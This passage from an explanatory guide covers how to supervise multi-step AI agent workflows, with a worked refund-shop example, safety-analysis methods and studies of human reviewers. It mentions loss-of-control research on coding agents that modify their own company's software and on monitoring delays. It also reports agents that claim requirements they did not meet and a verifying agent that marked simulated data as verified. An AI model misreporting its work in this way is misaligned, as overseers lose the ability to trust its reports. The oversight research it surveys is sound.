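The signs don't show how strong a loop is. The diagram looks the same whether the weekly job passes on 0.9 or 1.1 of each past error, so it can't show whether the error rate will level off.

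A causal loop diagram would not show the tax error, because it records the amount of a quantity but not what that amount includes. It would, however, show that any overpayments feed into the rule.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for decades to find weak parts in machines. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe a version for software. The analysts divide the system into components, write down what each is for, and list the ways it can fail, with causes and effects. They then score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for probability and for detectability. The product of the three scores, the risk priority number, ranges from 1 to 125 and indicates what to fix first. With invented scores, part of the shop's table might look like this:

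| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Misreads the order number | The shop refunds another customer's order | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Four | Uses the wrong tax rate | The amount is wrong | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Five | Pays twice | The shop loses a whole refund | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

A high detection score here means an error is hard to notice, which is the usual convention. Sulaman and colleagues print the scale in reverse, which would rank silent errors lower.

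Multiplying the scores can also rank failures oddly. A disastrous, rare and undetectable failure scores 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, which puts it below a middling failure at 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A supervisor should therefore look at high severity scores separately.

An analyst who fills in this table step by step would probably miss the tax error, because neither step has a failure to list. Sulaman and colleagues count interface errors among the possible causes, so a thorough analyst could add "receives a price that includes tax" under step four, but nothing in the procedure leads to that specific entry. They also note that FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time, whereas the overpayment comes from two choices that are harmless on their own.

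### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that involve no broken part. Its premise is that accidents come from inadequate control. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, divides it into five steps. In the shop, they would go as follows:

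1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The loss is money, and one hazard is a refund larger than the customer's payment.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Step five instructs the bank, for example, and the bank returns a confirmation.
3. Identify commands that could be unsafe, called unsafe control actions.
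4. Work out how each of them could come about.
5. Write requirements that would prevent them.

In the third step, analysts go through every command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the refund workflow |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that the situation requires | Step five never pays an eligible customer |
| The command itself is unsafe | Step five pays 144 euros for a 120-euro jacket |
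| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Step five pays 600 euros before the supervisor approves it |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | A lenient holiday rule stays in force until March |

These types also fit software built around language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies them to a safety-analysis tool that uses a language model. The paper lists hazards such as emailing a report while validation errors remain unresolved and calling the model without logging the call.

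STPA would probably reveal the tax error. After listing the 144-euro payment as unsafe, the analysts would ask how it could happen and examine the assumptions about the order built into each part of the workflow. This would lead them to the assumption about tax in step four, provided their analysis was detailed enough to cover individual numbers.

Even analysts who stop before that point have a useful requirement, because the hazard implies that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid. A program that compares the two amounts before step five pays the refund would stop the jacket refund, even though nobody had thought about tax. But it would not stop the 100-euro refund that results if two teams both correct the mismatch. A better rule is that a full refund must equal the amount paid for the item.

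*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find such constraints and software to enforce them by controlling which information may flow between an agent's tools.

The control structure can also reveal actions that nobody is responsible for and responses that come too late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agents change the company's own software. Working from documents that real companies had published, they found a named authority for widening an agent's deployment but none for narrowing it. They also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with the agents. A shop has similar gaps if three managers are allowed to loosen the eligibility rule but nobody is responsible for suspending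 the weekly job, or if an alarm reaches the supervisor after the evening's payments have gone out.

### Studies that compare the methods

The evidence that STPA finds more than FMEA is mixed. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared both with fault tree analysis, in which analysts work backwards from a failure to combinations of causes. In three groups of seven, 21 engineering and computing students applied the techniques to a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements than the other two but took longer. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

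More requirements are not necessarily better ones, and students with little practice may not resemble a company's own analysts. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and concluded that the results were similar to those of their own earlier STPA of the same system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also mention a comparison by Leveson and others on an aircraft wheel brake, in which STPA identified hazards that the industry's standard process had left out. Leveson invented STPA, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

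Carlucci and colleagues also point out that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. None of these comparisons measured how many analysts found a planted interaction error, which is what a supervisor would most like to know.

For a workflow as small as the shop's, it makes sense to start with the table of hand-offs, because it takes an afternoon and is the most direct way to find the tax error. It is then worth checking commands that nobody can undo, such as the payment, against the four types of unsafe control action, and drawing a causal loop diagram of the weekly job. FMEA is useful for ordinary breakdowns inside steps, which are the only failures the 9.6% estimate covers.

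### APSIS, an automatic search for hazardous wiring

Mapping a workflow by hand becomes impractical when it has dozens of steps and changes every week. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, built a program called APSIS that reads an agent workflow's design and searches for hazardous structures before the workflow runs. One case that motivated their work was a workflow in which an analysing agent and a verifying agent passed work back and forth in a loop with no exit, and a single run cost $47,000 before anyone noticed.

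APSIS first translates the workflow into a graph of steps, connections and shared state. It adds labels for behaviour that the connections alone don't show, such as whether a step can start without a certain input, or what happens when two steps write to the same place at once. It then compares the graph with twelve patterns in six categories:

- workflows that stall or never stop
- hand-offs where the receiver can't accept the type of data sent
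- routes to steps that don't exist or lead nowhere
- shared state that steps overwrite or read at the wrong time
- workflows inside other workflows that lack a required input
- steps with powers beyond their role, and requests for human approval in the wrong place

The categories come from bug reports. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports about 13 software frameworks for building agent workflows and judged 783 to be faults in the wiring. About three quarters of these faults appeared only when labels for behaviour were added to the pattern of connections.

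The test used 135 faulty workflows and the corrected version of each. APSIS flagged 84% of the faulty ones and 8% of the corrected ones, at a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow. Without the behaviour labels, it would have found only half of the faults. The frameworks' own validation tools found none. Three language models given the same six categories flagged 77% to 88% of the faulty workflows but also 49% to 67% of the corrected ones, so their warnings would be of little use.

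The researchers then ran APSIS on more than 40 open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown faults. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In an example workflow from NVIDIA, several steps summarised batches of data in parallel and wrote to one shared list with no rule for combining the entries. If two steps finished together, one summary could overwrite another, or the run could crash. An overwrite would raise no error, and a supervisor would be unlikely to notice it by reading the surviving summaries.

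The test included only faults that show up in a workflow's wiring, so the 84% is not the share of all workflow errors that APSIS would catch. The reported precision, the share of warnings that were correct, was 91%, but half of the test workflows were faulty. If only one in ten were faulty, and APSIS caught faults and raised false alarms at the same rates, just over half of its warnings would be correct.

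APSIS would almost certainly miss the tax error. It checks hand-offs by comparing declared data types, and prices with and without tax are both numbers. Declaring them as two different types would expose the mismatch, but a programmer who thought to do that would already have noticed the problem. APSIS also analyses only the workflow it receives, so it would probably not find the loop through the weekly job if that job were a separate program.

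### Where to put the checks

Once the map is drawn, the supervisor can estimate how much a check at a given point would reduce errors. Suppose a check catches 60% of faulty runs, someone corrects every fault it catches, and it never introduces an error into a correct refund. The share of faulty runs then falls from 9.6% to 3.8%. A second check that independently catches 60% of the remaining faulty runs lowers the share to 1.5%. If the second check misses the same faults as the first, the share stays at 3.8%.

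These figures apply only if the check can catch errors from every step, and a check before payment can't catch an error in the payment step. If each step errs 2% of the time, 7.8% of runs already contain an error after step four. The check reduces this to 3.1%, and errors in the payment step then raise it to 5.0%. Even a perfect check before payment would leave errors in 2% of runs.

| Checks | Faulty runs left | Faulty refunds a day, out of 300 |
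|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 29 |
| One that covers all five steps | 3.8% | 12 |
| Two independent ones that cover all five steps | 1.5% | 5 |
| Two with the same blind spot | 3.8% | 12 |
| One before payment | 5.0% | 15 |

The last good place to prevent a loss is just before the first effect that nobody can undo. For the shop, that means checking before the payment, because by the very end of the workflow the money has gone. The shop can delay that point by holding all payments until the evening. This gives the supervisor a few hours in which every refund is still reversible, but customers wait longer. A later comparison with the bank statement can find errors in the payment step, although the shop must then ask for its money back.

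Another good place for a check is between the refund record and the weekly job. A wrong refund left in the record may influence thousands of later decisions, and a check there needs to run only once a week. It can also catch errors from the payment step before they affect the rule.

The time needed for checking rules out some of these options. If a person needs three minutes per refund, checking all 300 takes 15 hours a day. The shop currently checks only refunds above 500 euros. If 5% of refunds are that large, the supervisor spends 45 minutes a day on 15 refunds. If those go wrong as often as the rest, catching 60% of the faulty ones lowers the overall error rate only from 9.6% to 9.3%, a reduction of about 3%. The checkpoint therefore guards against large single losses but has almost no effect on the error rate. Also checking a few small refunds at random wouldn't stop many errors, but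 it would let the supervisor estimate how common they are.

The value of a check also depends on what the checker can see. A person or program that sees only step four's input and output, a price of 120 euros with 20% tax and a result of 144, would confirm that the arithmetic is correct. With the original payment record, the same checker would notice the overpayment. Adding a second checker that has the same information as the first is therefore a poor use of money. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which verifiers that shared the worker's information added little.

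They also judged which kinds of control could have addressed the error in each of their 95 failed runs. An independent judge that reads evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed it in 74% of the runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the outside world in 43%. They made these judgements after the fact, without rerunning the agents with the controls in place.

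### How companies limit and review agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of current practice, though it is a year old. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use, with data collected between April and November 2025. Of the 60 systems with relevant data, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% carried out fewer than five. Of the 31 that reported how they checked their agents' work, 74% relied on people, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Some systems used more than one method.

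The interviews suggest that teams both check what an agent does and limit the damage it can do. Some agents could only read data and write reports for engineers. Others worked in an isolated copy of the system, where their changes had to pass automatic checks before going live. Agents that dealt with customers often needed a person's approval at critical steps. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also had people review some of the results. Experts reviewed the judge's low-confidence results and a random sample of its high-confidence ones.

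Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and their figures come from builders' reports and don't measure whether the checks worked. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the limits on steps may well be looser now.

A shop that can't review everything has to decide which cases to send to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested one way of doing this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers below a chosen confidence threshold went to human review, and the rest went through. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

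R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed 39.2% of its cases reviewed, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. The formula implies that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so no threshold worked short of reviewing every case.

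The exact review figures are less certain than the ranking suggests. Chatrath and colleagues chose the thresholds using half of the cases and a five-point safety margin, then tested them on the other half. Both systems ended well above the target, at an estimated 83% and 86% reliability, so some of the review may have been unnecessary.

Confidence is also the wrong signal for an interaction error, because an agent in step one could be right to report complete confidence that the message mentions 120 euros.

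The largest uncertainty is how accurate reviewers would be. No clinician reviewed the cases, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review gives the right result 90% of the time. Under that assumption, no arrangement can be more than 90% reliable, and every system needed more than nine in ten cases reviewed to reach a target of 85%. Sonnet 5's threshold would still qualify for the 76% target if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need them to be right 81% of the time.

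## Reviewing a run: what people catch and what they miss

The estimates so far have relied on guesses about how well reviewers perform. One example used a catch rate of 60% for faulty runs, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review gives the right result 90% of the time. In the experiments below, people caught between 30% and 65% of the errors in AI systems' work, depending on the study and on what they could see. The researchers chose which errors to show, so these aren't rates for everyday work, but they are still a reason not to count on 90%.

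### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers have more experience of supervising agents than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers described four forms of oversight, which have rough equivalents in the refund shop:

| Form of oversight | What developers did | Equivalent in the shop |
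|---|---|---|
| Control beforehand | Listed files that the agent must never delete | Forbidding refunds to a new bank account |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | Agreeing how to treat damaged goods before the run |
| Monitoring during the run | Glanced at the log and stopped the agent if necessary | Watching refunds as they go through |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | Checking finished refunds |

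The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked. Most of the tasks they delegated in production software were small, and one developer said a run usually took less than a minute. Those who looked at the log mostly skimmed it, or noticed only that a run was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so some preferred to stop it and start again with better instructions.

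Developers therefore did most of the checking afterwards, and they found it hard. They understood code less well when they had not written it, and the agents produced a lot of code. They also had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

The developers took shortcuts to cope. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many treated passed tests as proof the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know, and one developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the agents agreed.

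A supervisor using any of these shortcuts would miss the error in the 144-euro refund. The plan, "calculate the refund from the price and the tax rate", is sensible. Both steps pass their tests. A refund of 144 euros doesn't look odd in a list, and a supervisor who knows little about tax would probably defer to the workflow. A second agent that received the same price of 120 euros would agree with the first.

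Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is reasonable, since nobody can read everything and the developers did adjust their effort. One approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But interviews can't show how often a shortcut lets an error through. The study is also limited because 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the interviewers did, and because people now give agents much longer tasks than they did in 2025.

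### Silent defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when passed tests are misleading. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks, in two rounds of three. An AI agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on new examples or question the agent. The code had to pass hidden automatic checks before they could hand it in. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality.

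In each round, one task had correct code. Another had a blatant defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explaining it. The third had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). After each task, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%).

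| Program | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |
| Class tags | Merges "HIIT" and "hiit", then separates them again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
| Equipment status | Keeps the reading listed first, not the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
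| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Timetable | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |

The success rate varied ninefold between programs while confidence barely changed, so a supervisor's feeling of certainty is poor evidence that a result is right. Because the rate varied so much, the 39% average for these six defects could easily have been 20% or 60% with others.

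Time was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also informative, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, out of five, on the one they fixed. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones.

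### Where the checking stopped

Few participants simply accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each of the 71 sessions through the stages of a successful review:

| Stage reached | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something that a requirement made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
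| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

The biggest drop is between checking at all and checking something relevant. In 23 sessions, people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. The billing program shows why this often fails. It should add up a member's approved charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. It still gives the right total for an example without a refund, and for a test of cancelled charges, which the requirements also cover. A charge of 50 euros followed by a refund of 50 euros exposes the defect, because the total should be zero and the program gives 50.

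In another five sessions, the evidence was on the screen, but the participant did not see what it meant. These participants needed to know the right answer before they looked, and more data would not have helped them.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they aimed it better and understood the results more often. Their confidence hardly changed. One participant suspected after the first round that the questions contained a trap, so part of the improvement may come from knowing that the experiment was about errors. A supervisor who sees hundreds of correct refunds a day has less reason to be suspicious.

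Skill at the work itself also mattered. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, who rated their own skill. Still, the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need knowledge of the process that they don't get from watching it. This suggests the shop would do better with a reviewer who has calculated refunds than with one who has used agents a lot.

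### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after the blatant one, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues read this as a sign that seeing the agent fail makes people more careful, but that the effect fades after a single success.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers stress that the 9.1% comes from only six people. Participants also fixed roughly four in ten silent defects whether these came before or after the blatant one. If a failure made people alert and the alertness then wore off, the rate should fall back to about 40%, not to 9%. Either the correct task made people more careless than they had been at the start, or the figure is low by chance. A shop would still be unwise to rely on the occasional crash to keep its supervisor alert, since a silent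 error gives no such warning.

Some displays depend on the same kind of warning. VibeTrace, a tool described in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), draws a coding agent's actions as a graph and marks failed actions in red. This helps someone find a crash quickly, but nothing would turn red in the jacket refund because no action fails.

### Approving wrong checks

A supervisor may also have to judge a check that an AI system has written. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 programmers could do this. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and signals an error if it isn't. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and decided whether the assertion was correct.

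Participants judged 74% of correct assertions correctly but only 49% of incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Plain-language explanations brought no overall benefit. Participants were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, but poor explanations raised their average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation.

These rates would make a bad review process for the shop. With 29 faulty refunds among 300, a reviewer with these rates would flag 14 of the faulty ones and about 70 correct ones, so only one flag in six would be right. After learning how rare errors are, the reviewer would probably flag fewer correct refunds but also miss more faulty ones. Some of the studies below did not measure false alarms, so their catch rates mean little on their own.

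### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Dissanayake's and Kaufman's participants reviewed a single piece of code. Users of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system, have a longer record to review because its agent works through many web pages to answer a question or complete an errand. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the system, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

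In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once with the standard display, a long text trace with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child price, so it estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed. Many participants found the trace too wordy and repetitive to review comfortably.

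The second study tested three shorter displays, with the full trace still available. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display gave the answer as text with links to supporting screenshots. The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, and the assumptions that the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct:

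| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A sound plan can still go wrong in execution, and a summary of the plan leaves out the details that would show the error. The ranking of the displays is tentative because each had its own three questions, and the flowchart's may have been the hardest.

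For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. They compared it with the standard display using new participants, showing each question equally often in both. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, though this could also be chance. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

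In the reported averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. They also rejected two correct answers with the old design and none with the new one. Those two answers account for the whole difference in accuracy, so the new design did not help participants catch more errors.

One likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's claims. The researchers filled it in by hand from the trace, and if the agent had wrongly claimed there to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. They did this deliberately, because an automatic version might make the same mistake. In the shop, a line reading "refund amount verified" would be weak evidence if step four had written it. The list of requirements seems useful, but somebody other than the agent has to check whether each one was met.

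### Trace2Flow and the missing dependency

The experiment most relevant to workflow supervisors is in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), by Wu, Wang and colleagues. They built Trace2Flow, a program that turns the trace of a finished run into a graph much like the dependency graph a supervisor can draw before a run. Each box is an operation, and each arrow shows that one operation uses the result of another. The user can click a box to see the operation's inputs, settings and outputs, and can run the operation again.

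Twenty regular users of AI agents each reviewed two or three finished runs and said whether the agent had completed the task. In every session they had the prompt, a progress list and the final output, and in some they also had the graph. The researchers had selected only runs that contained an error, so the correct answer was always no. Participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the graph (30%) and in 15 of 23 with it (65%). They also answered 82% of questions about the process correctly with the graph, compared with 57% without it.

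The benefit varied with the error:

| Error | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant news articles go to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The list of non-fiction books is missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent reads the stored reviews but doesn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treats a fictional place in a CV as a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

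The customer-review task is the closest to a direct test of whether people can find an interaction error. The agent had to look up which reviews were already in a spreadsheet, classify the new ones as positive or negative, and add only those. It looked up the stored reviews but added every review it had received, including the old ones. The agent failed to use the lookup results to decide which reviews to add, but someone who examined the steps separately would see a successful lookup, sensible classifications and a successful update.

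Two of six people found this error with the graph, and nobody found it without. The improvement could easily be luck. If the graph had no effect and two of the 11 sessions were going to succeed anyway, both would fall in the graph group 27% of the time. The result does show that the error was hard to see even with a picture of the workflow, since four of the six people looked at a graph with a missing arrow and judged the run successful.

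A missing arrow is harder to notice than one that goes to the wrong place. In the news task, participants could follow an arrow and see that the articles ended up in the wrong place. The book list was missing, but the other lists made its absence conspicuous. One participant saw branches for the first and second sheets and concluded that there should be a third. The review graph contained no similar hint. To notice the gap, a person had to know that the update needed the result of the lookup, then check whether an arrow connected them. A map made before the run would help, because the reviewer could compare the expected arrows with the actual ones.

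The tax error in the refund workflow would probably be even harder to catch, because no arrow is missing and the graph of a faulty run looks exactly like the graph of a correct one.

### Cross-checking

Wu and colleagues also recorded how people reviewed. They counted it as cross-checking when a participant compared sources, for example the prompt with the output, or the result of a rerun step with the final spreadsheet.

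| What the participant did | Correct without graph | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 | None did this |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 | None did this |
| Looked only at the graph | Not possible | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at output and graph separately | Not possible | 4 of 8 |
| Cross-checked | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

Cross-checkers were right in 17 of 23 sessions, and everyone else was right in 5 of 23. People who looked only at the output tended to check whether the expected files and rows were there, but not whether their contents were right. One participant saw three CVs and three rows in the results and assumed the screening had worked.

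Participants chose whether to cross-check, so the more careful or capable ones may have done it more often and succeeded for other reasons. The graph also seems to have done more than encourage cross-checking, since only slightly more people cross-checked with it (13) than without it (10). If people without the graph had cross-checked as often as those with it, with the same success as before, they would have been right in about 37% of sessions, compared with 65% for people with the graph. The rest of the gain presumably came from having something better to compare the output with.

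A serious weakness of the study is that every run contained an error. A participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100%, so we can't tell from the figures how many correct runs the graph would lead people to reject. The graph may mainly have made participants more critical.

### Why a graph helped in one study but not the other

The flowchart came last among the Magentic-UI displays, while the graph in Trace2Flow more than doubled the rate of correct judgements. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with two other summaries, and Wu and colleagues compared their graph with a progress list alone. A graph could be more helpful than a progress list but less helpful than a list of requirements. No study has compared a graph with a list of requirements on the same runs.

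Chance could also explain the result. The flowchart's 39% comes from only 23 judgements, and each display had different questions, so one hard question can change the ranking of the displays.

The displays also differed. The flowchart showed the order of actions, with screenshots behind some of the boxes. Trace2Flow's arrows showed which operation used which result, and participants could inspect the data at each point. Only a graph like Trace2Flow's can show that a step ignored something it should have used.

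The most important difference between the two studies is probably the type of error. Magentic-UI's agent answered questions from web pages, and its typical mistakes were overlooked conditions and wrong facts, which don't change the shape of a flowchart. Three of Trace2Flow's four errors did change the graph. The fourth was a fictional place in the CV, and there the graph raised correct judgements only from two in six to three in six. So even in Trace2Flow, the graph helped little with an error of content, as the Magentic-UI result would suggest. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the reasons people gave. A graph of a sensible process is reassuring even when the content is wrong.

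A language model builds Trace2Flow's graph from the trace, and Wu and colleagues checked its accuracy only on the tasks in their study. On other tasks, the model might draw a plausible arrow that the run did not contain, and the graph would then hide the error that people most need help with.

### Which studies test reasoning across steps

Most of this evidence is about reviewing an output. Dissanayake's participants judged one function at a time, and Kaufman's judged one assertion. The class-tag program comes closest to an interaction error, because its merging step worked and its sorting step then undid the result, but both steps were in one short function that participants could read from top to bottom.

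In the Magentic-UI studies, participants reviewed runs with many steps but had to judge only whether the final answer was right. They could find out by doing the task themselves in a browser, as many did in the third study. Someone who looks up an aquarium's prices, for example, can check the agent's answer without reasoning about how its steps fit together.

Only Trace2Flow included errors in the connections between steps. The clearest cases are its news and review tasks, where people judged correctly in 1 of 11 sessions without the graph and 7 of 12 with it. This is the only direct evidence here on whether reviewers can find errors between steps, and it includes no case like the tax error, in which the connection is right but the two steps interpret the data differently. None of the studies tested participants' general systems thinking, so they can't show whether people who are good at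 it make better reviewers.

### A review procedure for the refund workflow

The findings support a fairly specific way of reviewing a run. No study has tested these steps together, and their order is a judgement, but each responds to a way in which participants went wrong. For the jacket refund, a supervisor would proceed as follows:

1. *Write down what must be true before opening the trace.* The shop must refund what the customer paid for the item, to the person who paid, and only once. Writing this first gives the supervisor something to compare the run with, before a reasonable-looking process has had a chance to persuade.
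2. *Compare the result with a source that the workflow did not produce.* The original payment record shows 120 euros and the refund is 144, so the refund is wrong. The supervisor has found the error without knowing anything about its cause.
3. *Follow the important values across each hand-off.* Step one passed on 120 as the price. The supervisor opens step four, sees that it added 20% to that number, and asks whether the price already included tax.
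4. *Look for results that no later step used.* Suppose the shop adds a search for earlier refunds of the same item. A line in the trace saying that the search succeeded isn't enough. The supervisor has to see that step five received the answer and acted on it.
5. *Try a case that would come out wrong if the suspicion is correct.* A tax-free book gets the right refund with or without the fault, so it proves nothing. A second taxed item should again come out 20% too high. The supervisor runs this with the payment step switched off.
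6. *Record the evidence, not the confidence.* "Payment record 120, refund 144" lets a colleague check the decision. "Looks fine, fairly sure" does not.

The second step alone catches the jacket error and takes less than a minute, so a supervisor with time for only one check should do that one. The other steps are for errors that leave the amount correct. A refund might match the payment record and still go to an ineligible customer because step three ignored the date of purchase.

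Software can help with the fourth step too. AgentPex, described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks whether the trace complies with them. In 424 traces from simulated customer service, it found violations that scoring by outcome alone had missed. But it may miss mistakes the instructions don't cover, and the refund shop's instructions don't specify whether a price includes tax.

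The full procedure might take five minutes per refund, so checking ten a day would take 50 minutes. The supervisor should pick the ten at random and keep the number fixed. Choosing only refunds that look suspicious would miss the silent errors, and checking fewer after a quiet week would mean relying more on the workflow with less evidence that it works.

When the shop estimates the error rate from the sample, it also has to allow for the faults its reviewer misses. If 9.6% of refunds are faulty and the reviewer catches 39% of those, as Dissanayake's participants did, the audit will show an error rate of 3.7%, and the supervisor may conclude that the workflow is better than it is. To correct the figure, the shop needs to know its reviewer's catch rate, which it can measure by planting a few faults in the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds.

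## Tracing a failure to its source and repairing the damage

Once a supervisor knows that a refund of 144 euros is wrong, someone has to find the source of the error and repair the damage it has already done. The step where an error shows up is often not the step that caused it. Step five paid the 144 euros, but that was the amount it received from step four.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) explains why the trace of a failed run can mislead a supervisor about which step caused the failure. An early step may introduce an error that becomes visible only after several other steps have worked on it, or a late step may misread input that was correct until then. Some mistakes in a trace do no harm because a later step corrected them. A supervisor therefore can't assume that the first or last strange line marks the cause.

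### Where errors enter and where they show

Wang and colleagues measured how far the original error was from the visible failure in 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs from a collection called Who&When, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through, or step nine of a 50-step run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

The 18% figure is early partly because of the annotation method. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs under instructions to mark the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. People also labelled the 88 runs, marking the step whose correction would have saved the run. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Where Claude's choice was earlier, an agent had usually written a wrong assumption into its plan or notes, and the step that people labelled merely followed from it.

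In 72% of the 95 runs, the trace contained contrary evidence by the time the run failed, but in 88% of these cases the agents did nothing about it. Usually an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Someone tracing a failure can look for the first observation in the trace that conflicts with the final result, because it often points to the belief that was wrong.

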